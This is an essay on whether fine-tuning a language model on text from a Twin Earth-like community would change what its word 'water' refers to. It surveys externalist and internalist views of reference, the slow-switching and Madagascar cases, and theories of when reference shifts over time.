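# Slow switching in language models: when fine-tuning on another environment's text changes what a word refers to

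## What is a slow switch, and how could a language model undergo one?

Slow switching is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind and language. A person unknowingly moves from Earth to a planet where people use the word "water" for a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. On the first day, the traveller's word "water" still refers to the liquid on Earth. Many philosophers hold that after some years it refers to the new liquid, although the traveller has noticed no change. Tyler Burge discussed the case in "Individualism and Self-Knowledge" (1988), and philosophers have since used it mostly to ask how well people know their own thoughts.

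A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns its words from text, and engineers often train it a second time on new text. The traveller's question therefore also arises for models. Suppose that people on Earth wrote the first body of text and people on the other planet wrote the second. What does the model's word "water" refer to after the second training? There is a large literature on the human traveller and an active one on whether a model's words refer to anything at all, but there seems to be none on a model trained on one planet's text and then on the other's. Anyone studying that case has to borrow arguments about people, some of which fit it better than others.

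### Twin Earth

The idea of a slow switch goes back to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), he argued that two claims cannot both be true: that knowing what a word means is being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both were true, two people in the same psychological state could not use a word for different things, but Putnam described a case in which they do.

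Putnam imagined a planet elsewhere in the galaxy called Twin Earth. It is like Earth, down to its speakers of English, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ, instead of H2O. This liquid quenches thirst and falls as rain, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from water. The inhabitants call it "water", but philosophers usually call it twin water.

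In 1750, neither planet had the chemistry to tell H2O from XYZ. Oscar, an ordinary English speaker on Earth at that time, had no belief about water that his counterpart on Twin Earth lacked about "water", and the two may even have been exact duplicates. Putnam argued that Oscar's word nevertheless applied to H2O, just as it would in 1950, and his counterpart's applied to XYZ. He concluded that "meanings" just ain't in the head, because the difference between the two speakers lies outside both of them.

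Putnam argues that the word already had this extension in 1750, although nobody could have said so then, because of how people explain such words. Someone points at a glass and says that this liquid is called water. The explanation presupposes that the liquid in the glass is the same liquid as most of the stuff that speakers in that community have called "water". Whether two samples are the same liquid is a theoretical question, and answering it may take any amount of scientific work. A speaker in 1750 who saw a glass of XYZ would have called it water, and would have been wrong. On this account, chemistry later exposed the mistake but did not change the word's meaning.

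Putnam's second example doesn't involve another planet, and it matters more for language models. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and he said his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet his word "elm" referred to elms, as everyone else's did. Philosophers call this deference. A speaker who has never picked out an elm can still refer to elms by using the word for whatever other speakers, or the experts among them, use it for.

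Burge and others soon extended the argument from words to thoughts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes Burge's best-known case, in which a patient tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is mistaken, since arthritis is a disease of the joints. Burge then imagined the same patient, with the same body and behaviour, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a disease of joints and muscles. In that community, the patient would not be mistaken. Burge concluded that the two patients have different beliefs because their communities use the word differently.

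These cases led to externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and history, and not only on what goes on inside the speaker. What a word or thought is about, or means, is usually called its "content". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) mentions a less exotic case, the words "chicory" and "endive", which American and British speakers use the opposite way round. An American and a Briton who cannot tell the two greens apart may be alike inside in every way that matters, yet refer to different greens when each says that chicory is delicious.

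The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several critics of externalism. Eddy Zemach objected that pointing at liquid "around here" in 1750 would not have singled out H2O, and that Putnam stipulated the result he wanted. Tim Crane argued that Burge's two patients have the same dispositions to behave and so the same beliefs. Ordinary people gave varying answers when experimental philosophers asked them about such cases. Other philosophers accept externalism for one kind of content but add a second, "narrow" kind that depends only on what is inside the thinker. These disputes matter here because a slow switch can happen only if externalism is at least partly right. If Oscar's "water" always applied to anything sufficiently watery, moving him to Twin Earth would not change what the word applies to.

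### The traveller

In a slow switch, one person lives in both environments, whereas Putnam's twins each stay in their own. John Gibbons (1996) gives probably the clearest version, told in the first person, in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*. Someone moves him to Twin Earth while he sleeps. He wakes in a place that looks just like the one where he fell asleep, unaware that anything has happened. When he points at some XYZ and says "That's water", what he says is false, because his word and his thoughts are still about H2O. Over the next several years he drinks XYZ, bathes in it, and talks about it with people who have always called it "water". Eventually, when he points at some XYZ and says "That's water", what he says is true.

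The change should not happen at once. A newcomer who calls XYZ "water" is making the same mistake that Putnam's speaker of 1750 would have made if given a glass of it, and a mistake does not change what a word means. Burge also held that a sudden move would not typically change the contents of a person's thoughts right away. The argument for an eventual change is that a word cannot keep referring forever to a liquid that its user no longer encounters and that nobody around him talks about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names two habits that the traveller acquires: using "water" in the presence of XYZ and using it to converse with Twin Earthians. Externalists disagree about how long the change takes and which of the two habits causes it.

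In *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), Paul Boghossian described a traveller, S, who moves back and forth between the planets without knowing it, each time staying long enough to acquire the local concepts. Boghossian noted that the new concepts might replace the old ones, or S might end up with both. He thought the second version was just as coherent and much more interesting, but he followed tradition and worked with the first. He had both Burge's arthritis example and Putnam's liquid in mind, so S moves between communities that use a word differently as well as between planets that differ in chemistry.

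S notices no change. If someone asked him, just after his Earth concepts had come back, whether he had lately had thoughts involving a concept very like arthritis but distinct from it, he would presumably say no, and on the externalist story he would be wrong. Burge had already written that the person in such a case has "no signs of the differences in his thoughts", in a passage quoted in a University of Notre Dame lecture handout, *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004). This drew philosophers to the example, because people ordinarily take themselves to have armchair knowledge of what they think, meaning knowledge that requires no investigation of their surroundings. If the surroundings fix part of what S thinks, and S has never investigated them, it is unclear how he could have such knowledge.

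### How a language model comes by its words

Understanding what would count as a switch for a language model requires a rough idea of how the model learns. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a language model is an artificial neural network made of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. When the model receives text, each unit adds up its inputs in proportion to the weights, and the network produces a prediction. The weights and the network's layout together determine how the model responds to any given input.

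The prediction concerns the next piece of text. Models work with tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and for each position *i* in a text the model computes a probability for every token that might come there, given the ones before it:

P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, token₂, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives a high probability to "be". During training, a number called the loss measures how badly the model predicted the token that actually came next, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Over millions or billions of examples, these adjustments produce a network that predicts well.

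Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The text comes from websites, books, articles and other sources, and may total trillions of words. Pretraining produces a model that continues almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning trains the same model further on a smaller body of material. To make a chatbot, companies fine-tune the model on sample conversations and then on human rankings of its answers. The thought experiment needs only a simpler kind of fine-tuning, in which the model keeps predicting the next token but in a new body of text.

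Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that pretraining produced rather than storing the new material separately, and no weight records which text shaped it. The model also receives words only as spellings. Each token starts as a generic list of numbers, which later layers refine using the surrounding text. People on Earth and on Twin Earth spell "water" the same way, so the word enters the network as the same token with the same starting numbers, whichever planet the sentence came from.

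### The switched model

Philosophers have already applied Twin Earth to language models, though without the move from one planet to the other. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use Putnam's case to argue that a word's natural history, the chain of past uses leading back to something in the world, can largely determine what it refers to. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), David Chalmers imagines two physically identical thinkers, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, who have no senses and deal only in language. The first will refer to H2O with "water" and the second to XYZ, because each belongs to a linguistic community that links the word to the liquid on its planet. Chalmers adds that if language models can refer at all, there is no obvious reason why what they refer to could not depend on their environment in a similar way.

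Whether a model's words refer at all is disputed. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), for instance, objects that a speaker who borrows a word's reference from others must intend to use the word as they do. We will assume for now that a model's words do refer. Chalmers's two thinkers, like Putnam's Oscars, each stay in their own environment. Burge went further and considered a person who moves from one environment to the other. A model could undergo a similar switch as follows.

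Engineers on Earth pretrain a model on Earth text. Call the resulting weights θ₀. At this stage the model's "water" refers to water. The engineers then make two copies. They fine-tune the first on text from Twin Earth, and this copy is the *switched model*. They give the second the same amount of further training on Earth text, and this one is the *control model*. The control is there because any further training changes a model somewhat. Comparing the switched model with θ₀ alone would mix up the effects of more text with the effects of text from another planet. If T stands for the training procedure, including its settings and the order of the examples, the two results are

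θ_switched = T(θ₀, Twin Earth text)

θ_control = T(θ₀, Earth text)

We have not yet specified what the two bodies of text contain. Putnam set his thought experiment in 1750 because he needed a date at which nobody on either planet could state the difference between the liquids. Modern internet text contains many statements that water is H2O, and modern Twin Earthians with their own chemistry would write just as often that "water" is XYZ. A model that moved from the first kind of text to the second would therefore encounter a contradiction, whereas the traveller's story depends on his encountering none. A human traveller who opened a chemistry textbook on Twin Earth would realise that something was wrong.

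We should therefore distinguish two cases. In the *silent case*, neither body of text includes the liquid's composition. In the *stated case*, Earth text describes water as H2O and Twin Earth text describes "water" as XYZ. The silent case is the one that matches Putnam's and Burge's stories. To build it, one would have to use only text written before modern chemistry on both planets, or else remove everything from modern text that reveals the composition. The second option is hard because deleting "H2O" would leave other clues, such as descriptions of the electrolysis of water into hydrogen and oxygen and of the chemistry of rust, acids and human digestion.

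The silent case has a striking consequence. Twin Earth, in the usual telling, resembles Earth so closely that even its events run in parallel. Its people could then have written the same sentences as ours, in the same order, about rain and soup and drowned sailors. The Twin Earth text and the further Earth text could match string for string. But a training run depends only on the starting weights, the strings and the procedure. Feed in the same strings, in the same order and with the same random choices, and

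θ_switched = θ_control

down to the last digit. The loss at each step of the switched model's fine-tuning would equal the loss at the same step of the control's. No question one could ask the two models would bring out a difference, and neither would any inspection of their insides. They differ only in history: one learned from people who were writing about XYZ and the other from people who were writing about H2O.

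Two models with the same weights are closer duplicates than Putnam's Earthling and Twin Earthian. Human bodies are mostly water, which Twin Earth lacks, so a Twin Earthian could never match an Earthling molecule for molecule, and philosophers have had to ask readers to overlook this. Weights are numbers, so they can be copied exactly. If an engineer mislabelled the two files, no one could discover the error by inspecting them.

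Critics of externalism may reject the view because it seems odd that two identical files should differ in what their words mean. This may be less odd than it seems. Boghossian, for a different purpose, described a currency in which every coin has the same metal, size and design, and only the mint that struck it determines whether it is worth five cents or ten. Someone holding a coin could not learn its value by inspecting it, but the value would still be real, and anyone with the mint's records could look it up. An externalist can think of the two files in the same way, though the critic disputes that reference resembles the value of money in this respect.

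In the stated case, the fine-tuning text says that "water is XYZ". When this sentence first appears, the pretrained model gives "XYZ" a low probability, so the loss is high and the algorithm changes the weights to make that continuation more likely. After enough repetitions, the switched model will answer "XYZ" to a question about the formula, while the control will still answer "H2O". This difference is easy to detect, but it doesn't show whether the word's reference has changed. The switched model's word may now refer to twin water, which would make its answer true, or it may still refer to water, in which case fine-tuning has merely taught the model a falsehood about it. Mandelkern and Linzen insist, as Putnam does, that the scientists who discovered water's composition did not change the word's meaning, so a new statement about composition is not enough to show a new meaning. The silent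 case avoids this difficulty because the model acquires no new belief about composition that could be confused with a change of reference.

### Where the analogy is loose

The traveller's word comes to refer to XYZ because he uses it around the liquid and with other speakers. A model that works on text alone can only read about the liquid. Its connection with other speakers also runs mostly one way during training, since the people who wrote the text are not talking to it. The model is therefore closer to Putnam's elm example, in which he can't tell elms from beeches but still refers to elms by deferring to experts, than to his water example. If deference is enough for reference, the lack of contact with the liquid may not matter much. If it is not, the model may never have had the kind of reference the traveller has.

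Unlike a person, a model also has no location in the relevant sense. The switched model's second body of text comes from Twin Earth, but its computers and users may never leave Earth. Suppose a gardener on Earth asks it how much water to give a tomato plant. The model was last trained on text in which "water" refers to the liquid on Twin Earth, but the gardener is using the word for the liquid on Earth. Burge's traveller rarely faces such a conflict, because the people he talks to after the move are the ones whose usage has been reshaping his own.

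The two cases also differ in timing. The traveller's exposure to Twin Earth continues unless someone moves him back, and nobody measures it. Engineers choose when a model's fine-tuning stops, and in the simple version of the case its weights stay fixed afterwards. They can also say exactly how many tokens of Twin Earth text the model has processed. That text may be a very small share of the total, since fine-tuning usually involves far less text than pretraining, while a traveller could easily spend half his life on Twin Earth. The engineers' precise records make it easier to say when the word changed its reference only if we already know what the change consists in.

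Finally, engineers can keep θ₀, the weights from before the switch, and still run the old model. They can put the same question to both versions, or fine-tune the old weights again on half as much text. The traveller can consult his earlier self only through memories whose content is itself in question. The thought experiment would need to include a way of duplicating him to allow similar tests.

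These differences change the puzzle but don't remove it. During fine-tuning on Twin Earth text, the model's "water" either stops referring only to water or it does not, and an externalist must explain what determines whether and when this happens. A second question is what the model could know about any such change. In the silent case, the switched model and the control would give the same answer, word for word, if someone asked them which liquid they meant.

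## Do a model's words refer to anything in the first place?

A word can change its reference only if it already has one, so if "water" in the pretrained model's output never referred to the liquid on Earth, fine-tuning on Twin Earth text can't change what it refers to. Philosophers disagree about whether a model's words refer at all, and those who think the words do refer disagree about why. The second disagreement matters here as much as the first, because each explanation of why the words refer implies a different account of what a slow switch would be.

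We can doubt whether a model's words refer to anything because a model trained only on text has never seen or drunk water. It has received only strings of symbols, and a symbol's shape doesn't determine what it stands for, since English speakers could have used "water" for gravel.

### Ants, Luke and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen answer this doubt in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* with two cases, the first adapted from Putnam. In the first, ants crawling through sand at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", but they haven't said anything, true or false. In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. What he wrote is false, because Kurt Gödel proved that theorem, not the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. But it is a false claim about Peano, so Luke's word "Peano" must refer to him.

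Mandelkern and Linzen then suppose that Luke had never heard of Peano until he read an article consisting of that one false sentence. He could not tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. He still refers to Peano because, unlike the ants, he belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano himself. Saul Kripke had proposed this picture of reference in *Naming and Necessity*. Someone first gives a thing its name, in a kind of baptism, and later speakers pass the name along a chain.

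If a model is trained on the article that Luke read, the sceptic will object that it receives only strings. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people have used those strings to refer to things, and that this history can fix what the strings refer to even if the model has no access to it. Luke has no access to the history either, since he wrongly believes that it leads back to the man who proved incompleteness. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text. If Izzy learned to correspond competently, most people would presumably accept that he referred to Peano when he wrote "Peano".

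Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled the matter. A model may not belong to a speech community in the way that Luke does, and belonging may require an intention. Luke would not meet this requirement if speakers had to intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs. More plausibly, speakers only have to intend, implicitly, to use a word as their community does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can do this, but they warn against holding models to a standard that children would not meet.

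If they are right, a slow switch changes the history the model inherits. Pretraining links the model's "water" to people who drank H2O and wrote about it, and fine-tuning links it to people who drank XYZ. Nothing inside the model has to record the difference. An earlier version of *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* noted that a model probably belongs to many speech communities, because its training text is so varied, and that this could make its reference indeterminate. The switched model's "water" might then not refer definitely to either liquid.

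Ordinary ambiguity is easier to resolve. When a model produces "Kim won't eat the kiwi", the neighbouring words usually show whether the kiwi is a fruit or a bird. The model's internal states can help too. In BERT, an early language model, researchers found that the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. Neither method would help in the silent case, where only the history separates water from twin water.

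### Why water and not oxygen?

A word's history may not be enough to ground its reference. In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Gary Ostertag argues against the view that it is enough, which he calls naive externalism. He starts from the idea that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, so a good answer has to cite a difference between the two. His example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in about one in ten of them. John's untreated syphilis can explain why he has paresis and his friends José and Maryan do not, provided that they never had syphilis.

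This applies to "water". On Earth, the word refers to H2O and not to XYZ because H2O figures in its history and XYZ does not. Ostertag accepts this explanation. But oxygen figures in that history too, since every river, glass or baptism that involved H2O also involved oxygen. The history therefore doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen.

Ostertag considers several repairs. One is that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who supposedly use "water" only around pure H2O, but chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, which isn't pure. Another is that speakers defer only to what chemists say in scientific exchanges, but usage varies even there: a chemist who needs a warm water bath wants ordinary water, while one studying the effects of isotopes means something stricter. To defer to exactly the right class of expert uses, a speaker also seems to need beliefs or intentions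 that pick out that class, and naive externalism was supposed to do without them.

The oxygen problem is real, but it is less serious for the idea of a slow switch than for the general theory. The switch is between H2O and XYZ, and Ostertag agrees that history can explain why a word refers to one rather than the other. The problem also arises for people, since something must explain why a human speaker's "water" refers to the liquid and not to one of its ingredients. Once human speakers have settled what the word refers to, by whatever means, a model may only need to adopt the same reference.

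Ostertag's other objection draws on Kripke's view that people who learn a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has not joined the chain that leads back to the emperor. If joining the chain requires such an intention, a model without intentions cannot join it. Ostertag allows that a model's output could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deference to other people's usage, but he doubts that either condition holds.

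### Inheritance without intentions

Steffen Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) that a model's design can play the role Kripke gave to a speaker's intention to keep a name's existing reference. Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. He argues that Kripke required the intention in order to exclude cases where a speaker knowingly gives an old name a new use, such as calling a pet aardvark "Napoleon". Something must therefore make a later use of a name continue the earlier one, but it doesn't have to be an intention.

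Koch argues that people can borrow a word's reference through an intention formed when they first learn the word. They don't need another such intention each time they speak, as long as they don't later decide to use the word differently. A model cannot make that decision, and its makers built it to use words as its training text uses them. Koch concludes that a model borrows the reference of its words during pretraining. He begins with proper names and extends the argument to "water" and "gold", because Kripke thought that speakers pass on words for natural kinds in much the same way. He notes that this continuity depends on how people build models, since they could train a system to depart from human usage.

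On Koch's view, as on Mandelkern and Linzen's, a slow switch would be a change in inherited history, but it is unclear whether fine-tuning would cause one. Perhaps the model borrowed "water" from Earth speakers permanently. A borrowed word keeps its reference until the borrower decides to change it, and the model makes no such decision, so its "water" would still refer to H2O however much Twin Earth text came later. Or perhaps fine-tuning is a second borrowing. It trains the model in the same way as pretraining, so whatever transmitted the reference of the Earth text should also transmit the reference of the Twin Earth text. Koch does not discuss a model that learns the same word from two communities in turn.

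Koch discusses a rival to Kripke's account that makes gradual change in reference easier to understand. Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. He thought Kripke's account could not explain why names sometimes change their reference although nobody intends them to. Koch suggests that in a model's case the "information" could be statistical data about the words that surround the name. As a model processed more Twin Earth text, more of that data would come from people writing about XYZ.

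Koch suggests in a note that a chatbot could pick up a name from a user's message. The borrowed reference would last only for that conversation, because most models do not train on what users type. So when the gardener on Earth asks the switched model about a tomato plant, the model might borrow the reference of "water" from the gardener. But it already has the word from its training, and Koch gives no rule for choosing between the two sources.

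In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), Mitchell Green agrees with Koch that a model's words have their usual meaning, but rejects his argument. Green doubts that models use words "in just the same way" as the people who wrote the training text. Models build vectors from statistics, which is not how people appear to learn words, and a model without senses cannot look at a beach ball and call it red. He also thinks Koch requires too little for a human speaker to refer to something. If someone used Barack Obama's name and then told us that she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had referred to him.

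Green's alternative comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who called merely uttering words as words of a language a "phatic act". Suppose someone knows which word in the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" is the noun and which is the verb, but not what the sentence means. If he utters it, his words still mean that the dog barks. Dust that settles on the floor in the shape of that sentence doesn't form words, because grammar played no part in producing the shape. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green infers that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry their standard meaning.

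A slow switch would then be a change of language, from the English of Earth to the English of Twin Earth. According to Green, if a model's training text often uses "Aristotle" for the philosopher and often for the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, the name in its output is ambiguous. Context will sometimes settle who is meant, but in other cases there will be no fact of the matter. "Water" might be ambiguous in the same way in a switched model trained on both languages, and in the silent case no context would settle what the word refers to.

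In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch defends his account. He says he was describing what people design models to do, so the mechanism need not resemble a human mind. He adds that a model's inability to recognise a beach ball doesn't matter, because causal theories of reference never required speakers to recognise the things they name. He then argues that phatic acts do need intentions, since someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not uttered the word. He also argues that grammar is too unspecific to connect a name to its bearer. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happens to have it, he has not referred to that person, even if his sentence is grammatical.

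The Twin Earth case supports Koch on this last point. The two planets' languages have the same grammar, so a model's sensitivity to grammar cannot determine which language it is using. Green would have to add something about where the model got its words, and that would bring back the causal history he hoped to avoid.

### Meaning supplied by readers

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that nothing can replace the speaker's intentions in determining what words mean. In Canada, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, whereas in Britain it may be about the trunk of a car. The speaker's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. More generally, they argue, any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions. She need not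 do this consciously. It is enough that she has one concept for the animal and another for the bat used to hit balls, and that one of these concepts leads her to say "bat".

They argue that models lack even this. Software picks a model's tokens by how often strings occur, so the tokens often don't match meaningful units. The token for "bat" gets the same number in both senses of the word. The same kind of network can process protein data or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its input as language. Finally, training rewards predicting tokens, so if a model has any intentions, they would be to predict tokens, not to talk about bats.

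The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because the shared number is only where the processing starts. That is why the BERT researchers could find separate clusters. The "boot" example is harder to answer, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye go from it to a case much like Twin Earth, in which a community speaks English*, a language with English syntax but a wildly different interpretation. A model trained on that community's text would plausibly learn the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude that a model's output is not causally sensitive to whether anyone can understand the text.

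An externalist can accept the case, because the silent case also involves two models with the same weights and different histories. A human traveller's intentions don't distinguish the two liquids either. When he arrives on Twin Earth, he has one concept that he expresses with "water", and nothing he is aware of intending singles out H2O over XYZ. His intentions may attach him to a community, whose history then determines which liquid his word refers to. The disagreement is therefore about whether training can attach a model to a community without an intention.

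Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain why the output seems meaningful. They say readers in effect pretend that a competent speaker produced it, and so give it an "ersatz meaning". On this view nothing switches in the model. A reader on Earth will take "water" to mean water, and a reader on Twin Earth will take the same output to be about twin water, whichever planet's text the model was last trained on. If someone moved the computer from one planet to the other, the ersatz meaning would change on the first day, without any fine-tuning.

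Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, go further and reject externalism for people as well. They are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in the speaker's mind. Like the philosopher P. F. Strawson, they hold that people, rather than words, refer to things. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same visual data, but the reader suspects an intention behind Luke's. Baggio and Murphy also object that externalists rely on a narrow class of words. It is unclear what the history of "democracy" would lead back to, or what place "here" refers to in a model's output.

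"Water" is one of the externalists' favourite examples, so the complaint about narrowness mostly doesn't apply to it, although Baggio and Murphy doubt that even natural kind terms have clear extensions. Their internalism is the more serious threat, because if they are right, nothing switches in the silent case for either the model or the human traveller.

Baggio and Murphy hold that a model does not refer, but they still want to call its statements true or false. They worry that if the reader's interpretation alone decided what a text is about, nobody could check a model's biography of Peano against the facts. They suggest that the text is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it. This "aboutness" works well when there is only one community of speakers, but with two it depends on which person we imagine, because someone on Earth would have been writing about water and someone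 on Twin Earth about twin water.

### Reference through design

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, looks for the missing intentions in the people who built the model. He agrees with Koch's critics that a model does not join a chain of communication. Training uses people's posts as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" appears in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant by it. He supports this by quoting ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, but these are poor evidence because a model can produce them by repeating what people have published about it.

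His positive argument doesn't depend on them. A thermostat has no intentions, but its display of 70.3 degrees can be true, because people designed it to show the temperature. Wheeler adapts the idea of a "proper function", the philosopher Ruth Millikan's term for what a thing is supposed to do. A language model's designers meant it to produce true and relevant answers, and to the extent that they succeeded, its answers are true or false. An exact duplicate that arose by accident, without designers or training on human text, would not be stating truths.

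Samuel Wheeler imagines sharing an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind. The shared purposes of the bank and its customers determine which one.

If Wheeler is right, a slow switch is a change in the designers' intentions, and the amount of text may hardly matter. Suppose that engineers on Earth fine-tune a model for customers on Twin Earth. Its "water" could refer to twin water from the day they release it. Now suppose that they meant to serve gardeners on Earth and used the Twin Earth text by mistake. This case is more like the traveller's, since nobody notices the move, but the engineers' intentions have not changed, so the word presumably still refers to water. Philosophers who look for a model's functions in the training process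 itself, as Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière do, might answer differently.

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Joo Yull Rhee (2026) accepts that a model may inherit a derivative kind of reference from human language, but thinks that this history alone does not explain how the reference guides what the model does. Rhee holds that we judge what speakers refer to by their whole pattern of use, including how they distinguish cases, accept corrections and keep to a topic. Training turns traces of that pattern into numerical relations inside the model. This may well explain how a model keeps Paris in France apart from Paris in Texas, but it cannot distinguish the switched model from the control in the silent case.

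The externalists have a good case that Luke needs very little to refer to Peano. But if he needs an intention to speak as others do, they have not shown that training can replace it. The traveller's problem therefore arises for a model only if the words in its output take their reference from the people whose text trained it. If they do, text from another community can in principle change that reference, and we need to know how much text that would take, and why.

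## When does a traveller's word change its reference?

Philosophers who discuss the human traveller rarely say how long the change takes. In the summary in PhilPapers' *Externalism and slow switching*, Oscar's word comes to denote XYZ simply "over time". Philosophers have thought harder about timing in a related case, where a place name shifts from one place to another without anyone intending it.

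### The name that moved to an island

"Madagascar", or some earlier form of the name, once referred to part of the African mainland. As philosophers tell it, Marco Polo misunderstood what sailors had told him and wrote about the place as an island. Other Europeans took the name from him, and it came to refer to the large island off the east coast. The real history is more complicated. John Burgess traces it in *Madagascar revisited* (2014) and, even with historical records, dates the decisive shift only to a century, suggesting the 16th rather than the 17th.

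Gareth Evans introduced the case into philosophy in "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973), as an objection to a theory he attributed to Kripke. Everyone who passed the name along intended to use it as earlier speakers had. If that were enough to preserve reference, "Madagascar" would still refer to the mainland rather than the island.

According to Noonan's *The Problem of Reference Change*, Evans thought the causal theory wrongly assumed two mechanisms, one that gives a word its meaning and another that preserves it. Evans held that there is only one mechanism and that it never stops working. For example, suppose someone accidentally swaps two babies just after their mothers name them. The man everybody now calls Jack is Jack, even though the mother who chose that name gave it to the other baby.

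This is why Evans held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information its users associate with it, rather than to whatever it originally named. The source has to be the dominant one because the information may come from more than one thing.

*Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference* (Koch and Wiegmann, 2022) applies Evans's idea about names to the word "water". When people from Earth arrive on Twin Earth, all their beliefs about "water" come from their dealings with H2O. As they drink and bathe there, they add beliefs that come from XYZ. The word's reference gradually shifts to include XYZ, and may eventually exclude H2O.

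Evans denied that dominance is purely a matter of quantity, so the traveller's word need not change its reference when more than half of the traveller's information comes from XYZ. He imagined a youth nicknamed Turnip who leaves his village. Many years later a hermit settles there, and some of the older villagers wrongly take him for Turnip. The name spreads, the old villagers die, and the young ones know "Turnip" only as the hermit's name. The name may then refer to the hermit. But if the stories about the youth mattered enough to the young villagers, it may still refer to the youth, however much they know about the hermit.

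Noonan explains that which of these outcomes holds depends on how the villagers would react to the facts. If they would say that the hermit isn't Turnip after all, the youth is still the dominant source. We could give the traveller the same test by telling him about the move and the chemistry of both planets. He might say that he has been drinking something other than water for years, or that what he drank as a child was not really water. The date of the switch would be the day his answer would have changed. But if he has no settled answer, or his answer depends on how the question is put, the test gives no date.

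Noonan thinks the appeal to reactions undermines Evans's theory in another way. Evans wanted an alternative to descriptivism, the view that a name refers to whatever best fits the descriptions people associate with it. But a descriptivist can also say that some descriptions count for more than others, and use the same reactions to tell which ones. A name would then always have the same referent under both theories. This is a problem for Evans's claim to have replaced descriptivism, but it matters less for dating the change in the traveller's word, since the date would be the same under either theory.

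In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans divided such a change into phases. At first the name still refers to the old thing. Later, when people have gathered a good deal of information from the new thing but kept much of what came from the old, the name refers to nothing. It refers to the new thing only when the old information has gone, which Evans thought would rarely happen.

This gives a range instead of a date, and the range could be very long. Someone who moved at thirty and still remembers his childhood might spend the rest of his life in the middle phase, and it is hard to believe that he would refer to nothing each time he asked for a glass of water. But Evans was describing a name used by a whole community, and nobody else in the traveller's new community has any information that comes from H2O. That information is a tiny part of what the community has, though it may be half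 of what the traveller has.

Kripke replied tentatively to the Madagascar case. In his example, someone sees Jones raking leaves, takes him for Smith and says, "Smith is raking leaves." The speaker's general intention is to use "Smith" for Smith, but on this occasion he also intends to talk about the man he sees. Kripke suggested that an intention of the second kind can override the first if it becomes habitual and common in a community, but he did not say how habitual it must be. The newcomer on Twin Earth similarly intends to talk both about water and about what is in his glass.

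### Counting contacts

Michael Devitt's theory comes closer to giving a number. It relies on groundings, which he defines in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* (2025) as causal links between a speaker and an object that the speaker is perceiving or once perceived. A name is first grounded at its baptism, and people ground it again whenever they use it of something in front of them. Other speakers can borrow the name's reference without ever having met the thing. If people keep using the name in the presence of something new, the groundings in the new thing eventually outweigh the old ones, and the name comes to refer to the new thing.

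Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, compares this to a vote. To find out when the word starts to refer to the new thing, we would have to know how heavily to discount old groundings and how much extra weight to give to uses based on present perception, and Devitt's theory specifies neither.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on them. Suppose the traveller spent *A* years on Earth, encounters the local liquid equally often on both planets, and each grounding loses half its weight every *h* years. After *t* years on Twin Earth, the two totals are in the proportion

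Earth : Twin Earth = 2^(−*t*/*h*) · (1 − 2^(−*A*/*h*)) : 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)

and they are equal when

*t* = *h* · log₂(2 − 2^(−*A*/*h*))

When the tie comes depends on the half-life, even if the traveller and the liquids are the same. For someone who moves at thirty, it comes about one year after the move if the half-life is one year, and about nine years after if the half-life is ten years. If old groundings never lose any weight, it comes thirty years after the move.

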